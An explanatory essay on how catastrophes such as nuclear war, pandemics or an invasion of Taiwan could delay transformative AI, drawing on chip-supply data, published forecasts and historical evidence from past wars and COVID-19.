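# Pandemics and nuclear war as causes of late transformative AI

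## What a setback is and what AI progress depends on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts of when it will arrive, called timelines, are usually based on trends in computing power, software and investment. These trends continue only while the factories, power stations and people behind them keep working. A nuclear war, a severe pandemic or another catastrophe that AI did not cause could stop that work.

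A setback is how much later transformative AI arrives because of a catastrophe than it would have otherwise. Setbacks could last from months to more than a century, and their length matters for anyone preparing today. A safety rule written for one company's models is of little use once a war has destroyed the company, but a store of food, a technical library or a refuge (a place or community prepared to survive a global catastrophe and help rebuild) might still help. Which preparations remain useful depends on how soon transformative AI would have come without the catastrophe and how hard its inputs are to replace.

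### Timelines in late 2026

Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution specifies how large its effects must be, but not what an AI system must be able to do. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, connect capability to effects by predicting that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, use a stricter term, "transformative AGI" (artificial general intelligence), for AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. They also require deployment at scale, and vehicles that automate every driving job would not be enough. The deployment requirement matters for setbacks because a laboratory could own a superhuman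 system years before the world had enough chips to run it cheaply. A catastrophe in those years would delay the transformation even though the invention survived.

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, are at the early end of the range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put even odds on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by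 METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. His median forecast for full automation is 2040, meaning he thinks it is equally likely to come before or after that year (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel falls in between, expecting superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). The three forecasts are for different milestones, which explains part of the spread.

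The rest comes largely from one disagreement, over whether AI systems can improve AI research many times over using a fixed pool of computing power. Erdil gives that about a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. The disagreement also affects how much a catastrophe would delay AI. If Kokotajlo is right, the chips already installed may be nearly enough, and a war that stopped chip production in 2028 could come too late to cause much delay. On Erdil's view, progress needs many more years of new hardware, so a catastrophe that interrupted the supply could cause delay at any point in those years.

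Longer timelines also leave more time for a catastrophe to interrupt AI progress, since a catastrophe can delay transformative AI only if it comes first. Counting from the end of 2026, that time is two years if transformative AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2028, and fourteen years if it would arrive at the end of 2040. If the yearly risk is small and constant, an interruption is about seven times as likely over the longer period.

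### What frontier AI needs

The scarcest input is the leading-edge chip, the most advanced kind of processor, which supplies the compute, or processing power, to train and run AI models. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, and virtually every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC's packaging process joins this memory to the processor in nearly every major AI chip.

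CNAS reports that a new chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Clean rooms account for much of the difficulty, because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. There is also no spare capacity to fall back on. TSMC's lines for 3-nanometre chips, the generation used in the newest AI processors, have run near or above full capacity since late 2025, and customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. TSMC now makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona and plans five more fabs there, which will slowly spread the risk.

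Data centres are concentrated in a few countries and companies, but they are easier to replace. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, found that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. It also estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. The largest sites, which draw a gigawatt or more, take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

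Those times apply only if there is a working electricity grid nearby. AI data centres had a power capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts by the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. Power stations are more widely spread across the world than chip plants, but few countries could power all of those data centres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts at around 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. If a war wrecked the American grid, much of the surviving hardware would have to go to China or be divided among many countries.

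Capital comes from the same few companies that own the compute. The five plan to spend almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data centre typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, chips included. At that price, replacing every AI data centre that existed at the end of 2025 would cost roughly $890 billion, a little over one year of the five companies' planned spending. Only a rich world could pay that quickly, and investors can withdraw long before anyone runs out of money. Memory makers cut their spending on new plants in 2023 and 2024 because they were losing money, which partly caused the shortage of 2026.

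Researchers are more widely spread than machines. Stanford HAI's data, which exclude China, count about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,500 in India and 48,500 in Germany. Far fewer people have experience building the largest models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of them. About 42% of the Americans in the count hold doctorates, and training a replacement to that level takes most of a decade after leaving school and requires surviving teachers. If AI comes to automate AI research, losing researchers will affect the timeline less, and losing chips will affect it more.

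Written algorithms are the easiest input to replace, provided that a copy survives. Published papers and open-source code are stored on millions of computers, but the recipes for the best models are less widely shared. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only four. A catastrophe that destroyed a handful of companies could therefore erase methods that nobody else has recorded, though the general principles would survive in university libraries.

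Tacit knowledge, the skill people have gained from practice but not written down, is the hardest input to measure. Stanford HAI describes "decades of accumulated expertise" as a barrier to entry at every layer of the chip supply chain. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* explains this with experience curves, in which a plant's products get better and cheaper the more it makes and the longer it makes them, because know-how builds up in the staff and the machinery. For example, engineers building a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton after the Second World War found that ordinary vacuum tubes from large production runs were often more reliable than premium tubes sold for long life. So blueprints alone would not restore a lost industry. *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that if every fab disappeared but all the research survived, the knowledge would be "sterile", because people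 could make chips only by hand in small batches.

The same essay, whose cost figures are now old, also shows that fewer manufacturers can make each new generation of chips. About 20 could make chips at 130 nanometres, but only five could at 22 or 20. Losing the newest plants would therefore leave the world with older chips, which more factories can make. It would take far wider destruction to end chip-making altogether.

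### Four sizes of setback

| Setback | What is lost | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Months to two years | Supply: orders, shipping, power or staffing fail for a time, but plants and people survive | Existing plants restart and clear the backlog |
| Up to about ten years | Chips, chip plants and data centres, within a working industrial economy | Companies or governments build new plants, then fill new data centres |
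| Decades | Whole industrial regions, with their suppliers, skilled workers and wealth | Survivors rebuild the supporting industries before they can build fabs |
| A century or more | Industrial production and large-scale government across most of the world (a collapse) | Survivors regain the earlier level of technology (recovery) before AI development can resume |

The chip shortage that began during the COVID-19 pandemic belongs in the first row. Carmakers cancelled orders, and the chip plants, which were never in danger, gave that capacity to other customers. Demand then came back sooner than the carmakers expected.

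For the second row, the quantitative model in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* simulates military strikes on AI hardware and puts the likely delay at one to five years. In that model, destroying 90% of a country's installed compute and nothing else causes very little delay, because compute grows so quickly. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so each year's new chips add more compute than all the earlier ones combined. If a disaster destroys a share *f* of the stock, but the chip plants keep to schedule and the new chips have somewhere to run, the stock regains its old level after ln(1 + *f*) / ln(*g*) years, where *g* is the yearly growth factor. For *f* = 0.9 and *g* = 3.3, that is a little over six months. A developer waiting for ten times the original stock would wait less than one extra month.

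Destroying chip plants delays AI far more than destroying data centres, because it stops the growth in computing power. The world has ten or fewer frontier fabs and packaging plants, and in the simulation the greatest delay from hitting the supply chain is nearly ten times the greatest delay from hitting data centres alone. The effect shrinks as transformative AI gets closer, because developers have already installed most of the chips they need. No simulated attack in the final year of development delayed superintelligence by more than three years.

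One to five years is probably too low for a real catastrophe of this kind. The simulation assumes that a government pays whatever it takes to stay on schedule, and that researchers, grids and food supplies are untouched. If a fab takes four years and a large data centre takes 3.6, and the data centre has to wait for the fab, the total is 7.6 years. Losing funding or staff would add to that. Ten years is a reasonable upper bound while the surrounding economy still works. The lengths in the lower two rows of the table depend on judgements about how societies rebuild, not on similar arithmetic.

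A setback here means only a delay to AI, so its size can be a poor guide to human suffering. A pandemic could kill tens of millions of people but delay AI by only a few months, if the chip plants stayed staffed and investors kept investing. A blockade of Taiwan might kill very few people and still cut off most of the world's advanced chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a Chinese invasion of the island could do this without starting a wider war, because the sanctions that followed would shut down most AI chip production. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes how a blockade could frighten the American government into giving the country's surviving compute to its leading laboratory, which might then have more compute than before.

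The scale excludes existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. After extinction, nobody would be left to build transformative AI, so it would be prevented rather than delayed.

### Before or after transformative AI

All four sizes apply to a catastrophe that happens before transformative AI and delays it. A catastrophe that happens afterwards may undo it. An economy transformed by AI would still need chips, electricity, and people or machines to maintain them. If these were lost, stored copies of the AI models might survive with little to run them on.

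The transition between the two cases could take years. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI takes over AI research in 2027, but its spread through factories, hospitals and farms would need more hardware and time. A war in 2029 might then break out when a few data centres run superhuman AI but the rest of the economy is still familiar. By the definition used here, that war would come before transformative AI, even though its survivors would know that superhuman AI is possible. If a society develops advanced AI after a catastrophe interrupted or undid the first attempt, that is a second approach, and it could be safer or more dangerous than the first.

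## A 2023 forecast of wars, pandemics and depressions delaying AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that a catastrophe would delay AI. They wrote for an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, a funder, whose judges put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 0.4%. They listed ten conditions that must all be met, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied those probabilities.

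The first five steps are technical:

- inventing the algorithms (60%)
- getting AI to learn faster than people do (40%)
- bringing the cost of one human's worth of work below $25 an hour (16%)
- building cheap, capable robots (60%)
- massively expanding the production of chips and power (46%)

Together these steps have a probability of about 1%. The other five steps are interruptions that the world has to avoid. Two of them, regulation (a 70% chance of avoiding it) and delay caused by AI itself (90%), are not catastrophes. The remaining three are wars (70%), pandemics (90%) and severe depressions (95%), and the chance of avoiding all three is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%. So if the world were otherwise on course for transformative AGI by 2043, the forecast implies about a 40% chance that a war, pandemic or depression would delay it past that date.

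These three steps contribute little to the headline figure being so small, since without them it would still be only 0.7% instead of 0.4%. A reader can therefore reject the headline figure and still take the 40% seriously.

### Where the 40% comes from

The reasoning starts from how often such events happen. A once-in-a-century disaster, with a 1% chance each year, has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of happening before a deadline 20 years away. Many wars and pandemics would not delay AI for long, so each estimate must also include the chance that the event, if it happens, causes AI to miss the deadline.

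Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 5% risk that a depression delays AI past 2043. They count the Great Depression as the only one in about 200 years that slowed technology, which gives a 10% chance of another in 20 years. American patent applications fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. They guess that half of such depressions would delay AI past 2043.

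They put the yearly chance of a pandemic like the 1918 influenza at about 1%, or 18% by the deadline. Vaccines might arrive quickly, or the delay might be short, so they cut this to a 5% chance that a natural pandemic makes AI late. They add another 5% for engineered pandemics.

War is the largest risk. The two forecasters give a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war delays transformative AGI past the deadline, for a combined chance of 30%. Most of this comes from Taiwan. In 2021, six superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, put the chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years at 14%, which becomes 36% over 15 years at a constant rate. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invader could not run the company's plants because they depend on a constant connection to foreign suppliers of materials,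 spare parts and software. The two forecasters also put a 10% chance on a nuclear war between great powers, and guessed that 70% of such wars would be severe enough to delay transformative AGI past the deadline.

The 75% depends heavily on the deadline. The two forecasters thought that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come near the end of the period, so a delay of a few years would often be enough to miss the deadline. If AGI were due in 2030, a war that delayed it to 2034 would not affect whether it met the deadline. Their forecast for 2100 gives a 41% chance of transformative AGI. The chances of avoiding derailment rise to 90% for war, 95% for pandemics and 98% for depressions, because AGI could be delayed by decades and still arrive by 2100.

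### Objections to the forecast

Many of the long online replies to the essay discussed how its ten steps fit together. One reader noted that if the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in the cases where they do, they probably happen just before 2043. That leaves almost no time afterwards for a war or pandemic to interfere, yet the forecast puts the total chance of derailment, including regulation and delay by AI, at 62%.

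The forecasters answered that the steps do not follow one another in time. The first five give the chance of transformative AGI if nothing interrupts progress, and the last five give the chance that nothing does. This addresses the timing, but it is hard to reconcile with their reasons for raising the odds of war and engineered pandemics, which assume that AGI already exists. They replied that expensive AGI would come well before cheap, widely used AGI. That is plausible, but it means the extra risk applies only to the last years before the transformation, not to the whole 20 years.

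Another complaint was that the forecast counted some disruptions twice. The estimates for the technical steps drew partly on how slowly real projects go, and recessions, shortages and wars already slow those projects. Subtracting for these again would make the forecast too low. The forecasters replied that they had counted only the most severe events and had assumed a good fraction of those would not matter. This limits the problem, although it is unclear how much ordinary disruption the first five estimates already include.

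The list also included bad surprises but no good ones. One reader added an international race to build AGI, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each had a 5% chance of putting AI back on schedule, the forecast would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it would rise to about 3%. The forecasters agreed that including such scenarios was very reasonable. Omitting them is a serious problem for the headline forecast, but it does not affect the 40% figure, which concerns only worlds where AI was already on schedule.

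The most relevant objection to the 40% concerns Taiwan. The war estimate comes after a step in which the world massively expands chip production, which would probably make it less dependent on one island. The forecasters called this a great criticism and said they were perhaps too anchored to the present map of production, but they defended the length of the delay. If TSMC's plants stopped, they expected chip designers to need a handful of years to win capacity at Samsung, rework their designs for its process, fix early manufacturing faults and wait for new plants. The objection matters more the later the war happens. With TSMC still dominant, an invasion in 2028 would do about as much damage as they feared, while one in 2040 might do much less.

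### Premises that AI progress has overtaken

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would greatly speed up its own development. They pointed out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fueled them, and computers helped engineers design better computers, but neither caused a sudden jump in growth. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research has made that argument outdated.

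Their cost estimate also looks too high now. They took the human brain as the best guide to how much computing an AGI would need, and put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, which implied that hardware at the time was about five orders of magnitude too inefficient. The AI systems that are now speeding up research use far less computing than they estimated for the brain. They also thought that uncertain returns might deter investors from paying for enough chips and power, but there is no sign of this in the big technology companies' spending plans for 2026.

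The robot step has held up better. Transformative AGI also has to do physical work, and software progress alone does not supply the machines to do it.

According to the essay, readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years should substantially reduce the derailment estimates. A 40% chance of severe war over 20 years is about 2.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of such a war is about 5% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2040.

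### Yearly odds of nuclear war and pandemics

The largest survey of nuclear experts came out a year after the essay. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. Experts who gave high figures pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers and the decline of arms control, while those who gave low figures pointed to deterrence and the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

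Other estimates use different definitions. The research group Rethink Priorities combined several perspectives into separate figures for any nuclear war and for a war between the United States and Russia. The Nobel laureate David Gross, a physicist who does not specialize in nuclear policy, gives a higher number, which NDTV reported with a warning of catastrophe within about 35 years. At 2% a year, the chance of a war reaches one half after about 35 years.

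Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues give the most detailed figures for pandemics in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. They simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year, each with its own outbreaks, and counted how many included an outbreak above a given death toll. The disease-forecasting company Airfinity estimated a 27.5% chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by 2033, according to Fortune (2023). The 2023 forecast relied on a historical study of epidemics, summarised by Penn, which gives a range for the likelihood of a pandemic on the scale of 1918. The table converts the estimates for longer periods into yearly rates, assuming constant risk.

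| Event | Estimate from | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | Superforecasters, Williams and colleagues | 0.05% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | Experts, Williams and colleagues | 0.25% |
| Nuclear war between the US and Russia | Rethink Priorities | 0.38% |
| Any nuclear war | Rethink Priorities | 1.1% |
| Nuclear war | Gross, in NDTV | 2% |
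| Respiratory pandemic kills over 100 million | Madhav and colleagues | 0.6% |
| Pandemic on the scale of 1918 | Penn | 0.3–1.9% |
| Pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 | Madhav and colleagues | 2–3% |
| Pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 | Airfinity, in Fortune | 3.2% |

The nuclear figures differ by a factor of 40. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since a nuclear war could involve a few weapons and kill far fewer than 10 million people. The rest is disagreement that no data can settle. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that history can rule out extreme values, such as 1% a day or one in a million a year, but cannot distinguish 1% a year from 2%.

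The pandemic figures agree better, but Madhav and colleagues did not model laboratory accidents or deliberate releases, and they call their results a lower bound. But most of the pandemics in their simulations would be too small to set AI back by decades. Even their once-in-a-thousand-years respiratory pandemic kills only 2.8% of the world's population, or about 220 million people. They warn that their model is least reliable for events of that size, because a massive pandemic could provoke a much stronger response than they assumed, or make society collapse.

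The 2100 version of the 2023 forecast looks too pessimistic about war. It gives a 10% chance that war keeps transformative AGI from arriving this century. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Williams and colleagues cite, the median expert gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4%. Not every such war would delay AI for the rest of the century.

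The 2024 survey gives more support to the worry about Taiwan. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030 at 25%, and the median superforecaster at 19%, or roughly 4–5% a year. Both groups thought an invasion would about double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, although only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters answered that question. A war over Taiwan is therefore much more likely than a large nuclear war, and could also lead to one.

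### Whether AI progress makes war more likely

These yearly rates all assume that the danger stays constant, but AI may change it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards a 30% chance of an attack on Taiwan and a 10% chance of global war before considering AI. They settled on 40% for severe war partly because of how a rival government might react to an American AGI. A Russian leader, for example, could expect to lose export markets, military power and standing in the world, and might believe there was only a short time to act.

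Owen Cotton-Barratt sets out the reasoning in more detail in the essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war*. "Takeoff" here means a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research, so new technology, including weapons, arrives much faster. The essay builds on the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states fight even though war leaves both sides worse off than a deal would.

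The main reason is that states cannot always trust each other's promises. Suppose one country is about to build a weapon its rival cannot defend against. Both would be better off if the rival paid the country to promise never to use it. But once the weapon exists, nobody can enforce the promise, so the rival may prefer to attack first. Today the threat of retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. A country far enough ahead in AI might be able to destroy or block its enemy's forces, and the enemy could foresee this.

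Secrecy is another cause of war. If each side believes it is stronger and neither trusts what the other reveals, they may fight to find out who is right. Faster research gives governments more secrets and makes those secrets more valuable. Leaders could also make mistakes, because they would have to judge weapons that did not exist a year earlier and would have no similar crisis to learn from.

AI might also reduce the danger. Governments could use it to inspect each other's weapons programmes without exposing other secrets, or to find agreements that human negotiators had missed. Cotton-Barratt expects the risk to rise before such tools are good enough and before governments trust them. He also argues that not knowing whether AI will raise or lower the risk is alarming. If AI were equally likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war to a tenth or to multiply it by ten, the average risk would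 be about five times today's level.

The argument is untested because nobody has observed an AI takeoff. Its weakest point is the assumption that governments will recognise a decisive lead in time to attack. A government that doubts AI will be so powerful has little reason to start a nuclear war over it. But the argument holds even if only one nuclear power is frightened enough to attack.

If it is right, the extra risk comes in the last few years before transformative AI. By then, strikes on chip plants alone would cause only a short delay, but a wider nuclear war that destroyed power grids and cities could still cause a long one.

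### Why late AI may mean that a catastrophe happened

Catastrophes matter more to someone preparing for late AI than these low yearly odds might suggest, because they cause the delay in some of the futures where AI comes late. An example with made-up but plausible numbers shows how large that share of futures could be.

In this example, AI is "late" if it is more than ten years away. Suppose that without setbacks there is an 80% chance that it comes early, with its arrival equally likely at any point in the decade. Suppose also that severe setbacks occur at a rate of 0.5% a year, and that each one delays AI past the ten-year mark. A setback can delay AI only if it happens before AI arrives, and in the early cases AI arrives after five years on average. Setbacks therefore turn about 5 × 0.5%, or 2.5%, of the early cases into late ones.

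That is 2% of all possible futures. Transformative AI would be late in another 20% even without a setback, so it is late in 22% altogether. A setback is the reason in about 9% of those late futures.

Now suppose that AI progress looks faster, and the chance of early arrival without a setback rises from 80% to 95%. Transformative AI then arrives late for ordinary reasons, such as technical difficulty, in only 5% of futures. Setbacks delay it in another 2.3%, or about 32% of all the futures in which it is late. Setbacks cause delay only slightly more often than before, so their share has grown mainly because the other causes have become rarer.

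In general, if *p* is the chance that AI would arrive early if there were no setbacks, and *r* is the yearly rate of setbacks, the share of early cases that a setback interrupts is *q* = 1 − (1 − e^(−10*r*)) / (10*r*). The share of late futures that are late because of a setback is *pq* / (1 − *p* + *pq*). The table gives this share for three values each of *p* and *r*.

| Chance of early AI without a setback | Setbacks at 0.05% a year | Setbacks at 0.5% a year | Setbacks at 2% a year |
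|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 9% |
| 80% | 1% | 9% | 27% |
| 95% | 5% | 32% | 64% |

The rate of setbacks matters as much as the timeline. At the lowest rate, which matches the superforecasters' estimate for a nuclear catastrophe, catastrophes explain few late arrivals, even when AI otherwise looks almost certain to come soon. At the highest rate, which matches Gross's estimate, most of the futures in the bottom row where AI arrives late would include a catastrophe.

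The example also assumes that every setback is long. A two-year setback would make AI late only if AI had been due in the last two years of the decade. If such setbacks occurred at a rate of 0.5% a year, and AI otherwise had an 80% chance of arriving early, they would make AI late in about 0.7% of futures instead of 2%. An invasion of Taiwan is much more likely than a large nuclear war, but for this reason it should not count in full towards the yearly rate.

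Deliberate slowdowns also lower the share, because they count as ordinary reasons for late arrival in the example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave regulation a 30% chance of delaying transformative AI past 2043, the same chance they gave war. The 95% row doesn't suit someone who expects governments to restrict AI for a decade, however fast the technology is moving.

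## What past wars and pandemics did to science and chip supply

The estimates so far depend on guesses about how long a war or pandemic would delay AI. No catastrophe has interrupted AI for long enough to test those guesses, but several have disrupted the science and chip supply that AI depends on. In the world wars, countries lost scientists, laboratories and whole city centres. COVID-19 closed laboratories, and a chip shortage followed. In 2026 a war with Iran cut off much of the gas and helium that Asian chipmakers use.

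### Lost scientists and lost buildings

Good university departments usually have both good scientists and good laboratories, so it is hard to tell which accounts for their results. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, separated the effects of the two by studying two shocks to German and Austrian science. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Neither shock depended on how well a department's research was going. Some departments lost many scientists, some lost many buildings, and others lost little of either, so comparing their later publications shows the effect of each kind of loss.

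When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. (A standard deviation measures how widely output normally varies.) Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily.

Ordinary builders can replace a laboratory once someone pays them. Replacing a leading scientist takes longer, because other people's work depends on that person. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) summarises research showing that leading scientists make their co-authors more productive, attract other good scientists to their universities, draw researchers into promising fields and train doctoral students. A department that lost its best physicist in 1933 therefore also lost colleagues and students who would have come later, and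 filling the vacant post did not make up for that loss.

This result only partly applies to AI. University science in the 1930s needed modest equipment, and a mathematician could work almost anywhere. Frontier AI needs chip plants that take years to build and depend on the unwritten skill of their staff. The German evidence is therefore a good reason to worry about losing the engineers who run those plants, but it is weak evidence that the plants would be easy to replace.

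The German figures also overstate what the world lost. Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and kept working, so Britain and the United States gained part of what Germany lost. If a catastrophe killed the same number of scientists, no other country would gain from their work in this way.

### Scientists cut off from foreign research

Wars can slow research even when laboratories and their staff are unharmed. The First World War split the scientific world into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists punished their German and Austrian colleagues with a boycott that lasted until June 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger used this separation to measure how much scientists depend on meeting each other and reading each other's work.

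Librarians at Harvard stamped each journal with the date it arrived. The stamps show that before World War I, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard. By 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Meetings nearly stopped as well. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

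Scientists' citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to work from their own country. Hostility could explain the drop, so the three economists also checked citations to enemy research from before the war, which scientists had already had the chance to read. Those citations did not fall disproportionately, so the more likely explanation is that scientists did not know about the new work.

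To find out whether this ignorance slowed research, they compared fields that had relied on foreign discoveries with fields that had relied on domestic ones. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on research from the other camp, unlike American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign work also produced less research worthy of a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

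The economists also tested a rival explanation, that the war disrupted some fields more than others. They collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at a higher rate. The result also held when they left out chemists, many of whom had been working on poison gas.

Losing access to the best 1% of papers reduced scientists' productivity at least twice as much as losing access to the best 3% or 5%. The most productive scientists had by far the largest falls in output.

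If a field works at 70% of its normal rate for the 12 years from 1914 to 1926, it ends the period about 3.6 years behind. This estimate is rough because papers are an imperfect measure of progress and the 30% is a comparison between two fields. The estimated delay is still years long, even though the war killed few civilians in the country and damaged none of its universities.

A similar split between, say, American and Chinese AI researchers would probably do less harm. Papers now cross borders in seconds and would be hard to stop. The leading AI companies already withhold their most valuable methods, so a boycott would take less from them than it took from the biochemists of 1914. It could still stop researchers from moving between countries, which is one of the main ways unwritten skill spreads.

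### The regrowth of bombed cities

American bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and two-thirds of those cities' productive capacity. It killed about 300,000 people and left 40% of the cities' residents homeless. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reviews research which found that the populations of Japanese cities still returned to their pre-war trends in about two decades. In a later study of 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a bombed city typically regained both its share of the country's manufacturing and the particular industries it had before.

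These cities mostly lost buildings. In cities with any casualties, deaths averaged about 1% of the population, and most of the people missing from the census had moved away because their homes were gone. Many could return with their skills. This agrees with the German evidence that a place can recover from heavy physical damage if its people survive.

The bombed cities also had intact neighbours that could supply workers, goods and customers as they rebuilt. About 80% of the 300 or so larger Japanese cities were almost untouched by the bombing, including Kyoto, and Sapporo was mostly out of the bombers' range.

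Economists measured the recovery by each city's size relative to other Japanese cities. The result therefore shows that bombed cities caught up with unbombed ones, but not how quickly Japan as a whole recovered. If bombs had flattened every city equally, relative sizes would hardly have changed, and the same measure would have shown almost no damage.

The evidence on outside help is mixed. Government money for rebuilding particular cities accounted for less than one percentage point of population growth in Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki between 1947 and 1960, when those cities grew by 55% to 96%. But those sums leave out food aid and industrial subsidies, most of which went to the country as a whole, and a comparison between cities cannot measure help that all of them received.

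Broadstreet describes a 2004 study which found that bombed West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones had, while East German cities did not follow the same pattern. West Germany had American aid and trade with the rest of western Europe. The Soviet Union removed machinery from the East as reparations, and the East German state decided what to rebuild. The difference fits the idea that outside help matters, but it could also be due to central planning.

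Hiroshima is the hardest case because so many of its people died. The city government estimates that the atomic bomb had killed 140,000 of about 350,000 people by the end of 1945. The bomb also destroyed almost every structure within two kilometres of the centre. In *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, Takeda and Yamagishi (2024) collected block-by-block records of where people lived and worked, and found that the ruined centre was the city's main hub again within five years.

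Natural advantages such as altitude and access to water did not explain the recovery of Hiroshima's city centre. Takeda and Yamagishi built a model in which people benefit from living and working near others, so they choose locations partly by where they expect others to go. Without those benefits, the model could not reproduce the recovery. With them, the centre could either recover or stay empty, depending on which outcome people expected. Recovery plans, surviving property rights, the old tram network and popular stories about rebuilding may have encouraged residents to return.

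Davis and Weinstein found no sign of such alternative outcomes in their data on industries. The two results are compatible, since people may commonly expect recovery after wars, which would leave few examples of the other outcome. But if Takeda and Yamagishi are right, recovery is less automatic than the Japanese record suggests. The recovery of a wrecked chip industry would similarly depend on expectations. A supplier of specialised chemicals has little reason to return to a ruined industrial park unless it expects the chip plant to return, and the plant's owner has to make the same judgement about the supplier.

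### COVID-19 and the chip shortage

COVID-19 cut scientists' working hours long before it had killed many of them. In *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 4,500 senior researchers in the United States and Europe in April 2020. Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54, and their research time by about 24%. Laboratory scientists lost the most research time, while people in fields that need little equipment, such as mathematics and computer science, lost the least. Having a child under six was one of the strongest predictors of lost research time.

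If that 24% loss had lasted for six months, scientists would have lost about six weeks of research. A second survey, run by some of the same researchers in January 2021, found that working hours had mostly recovered. But scientists who had not switched to studying COVID-19 had started about a third fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019, so some of the loss probably came later, as fewer papers.

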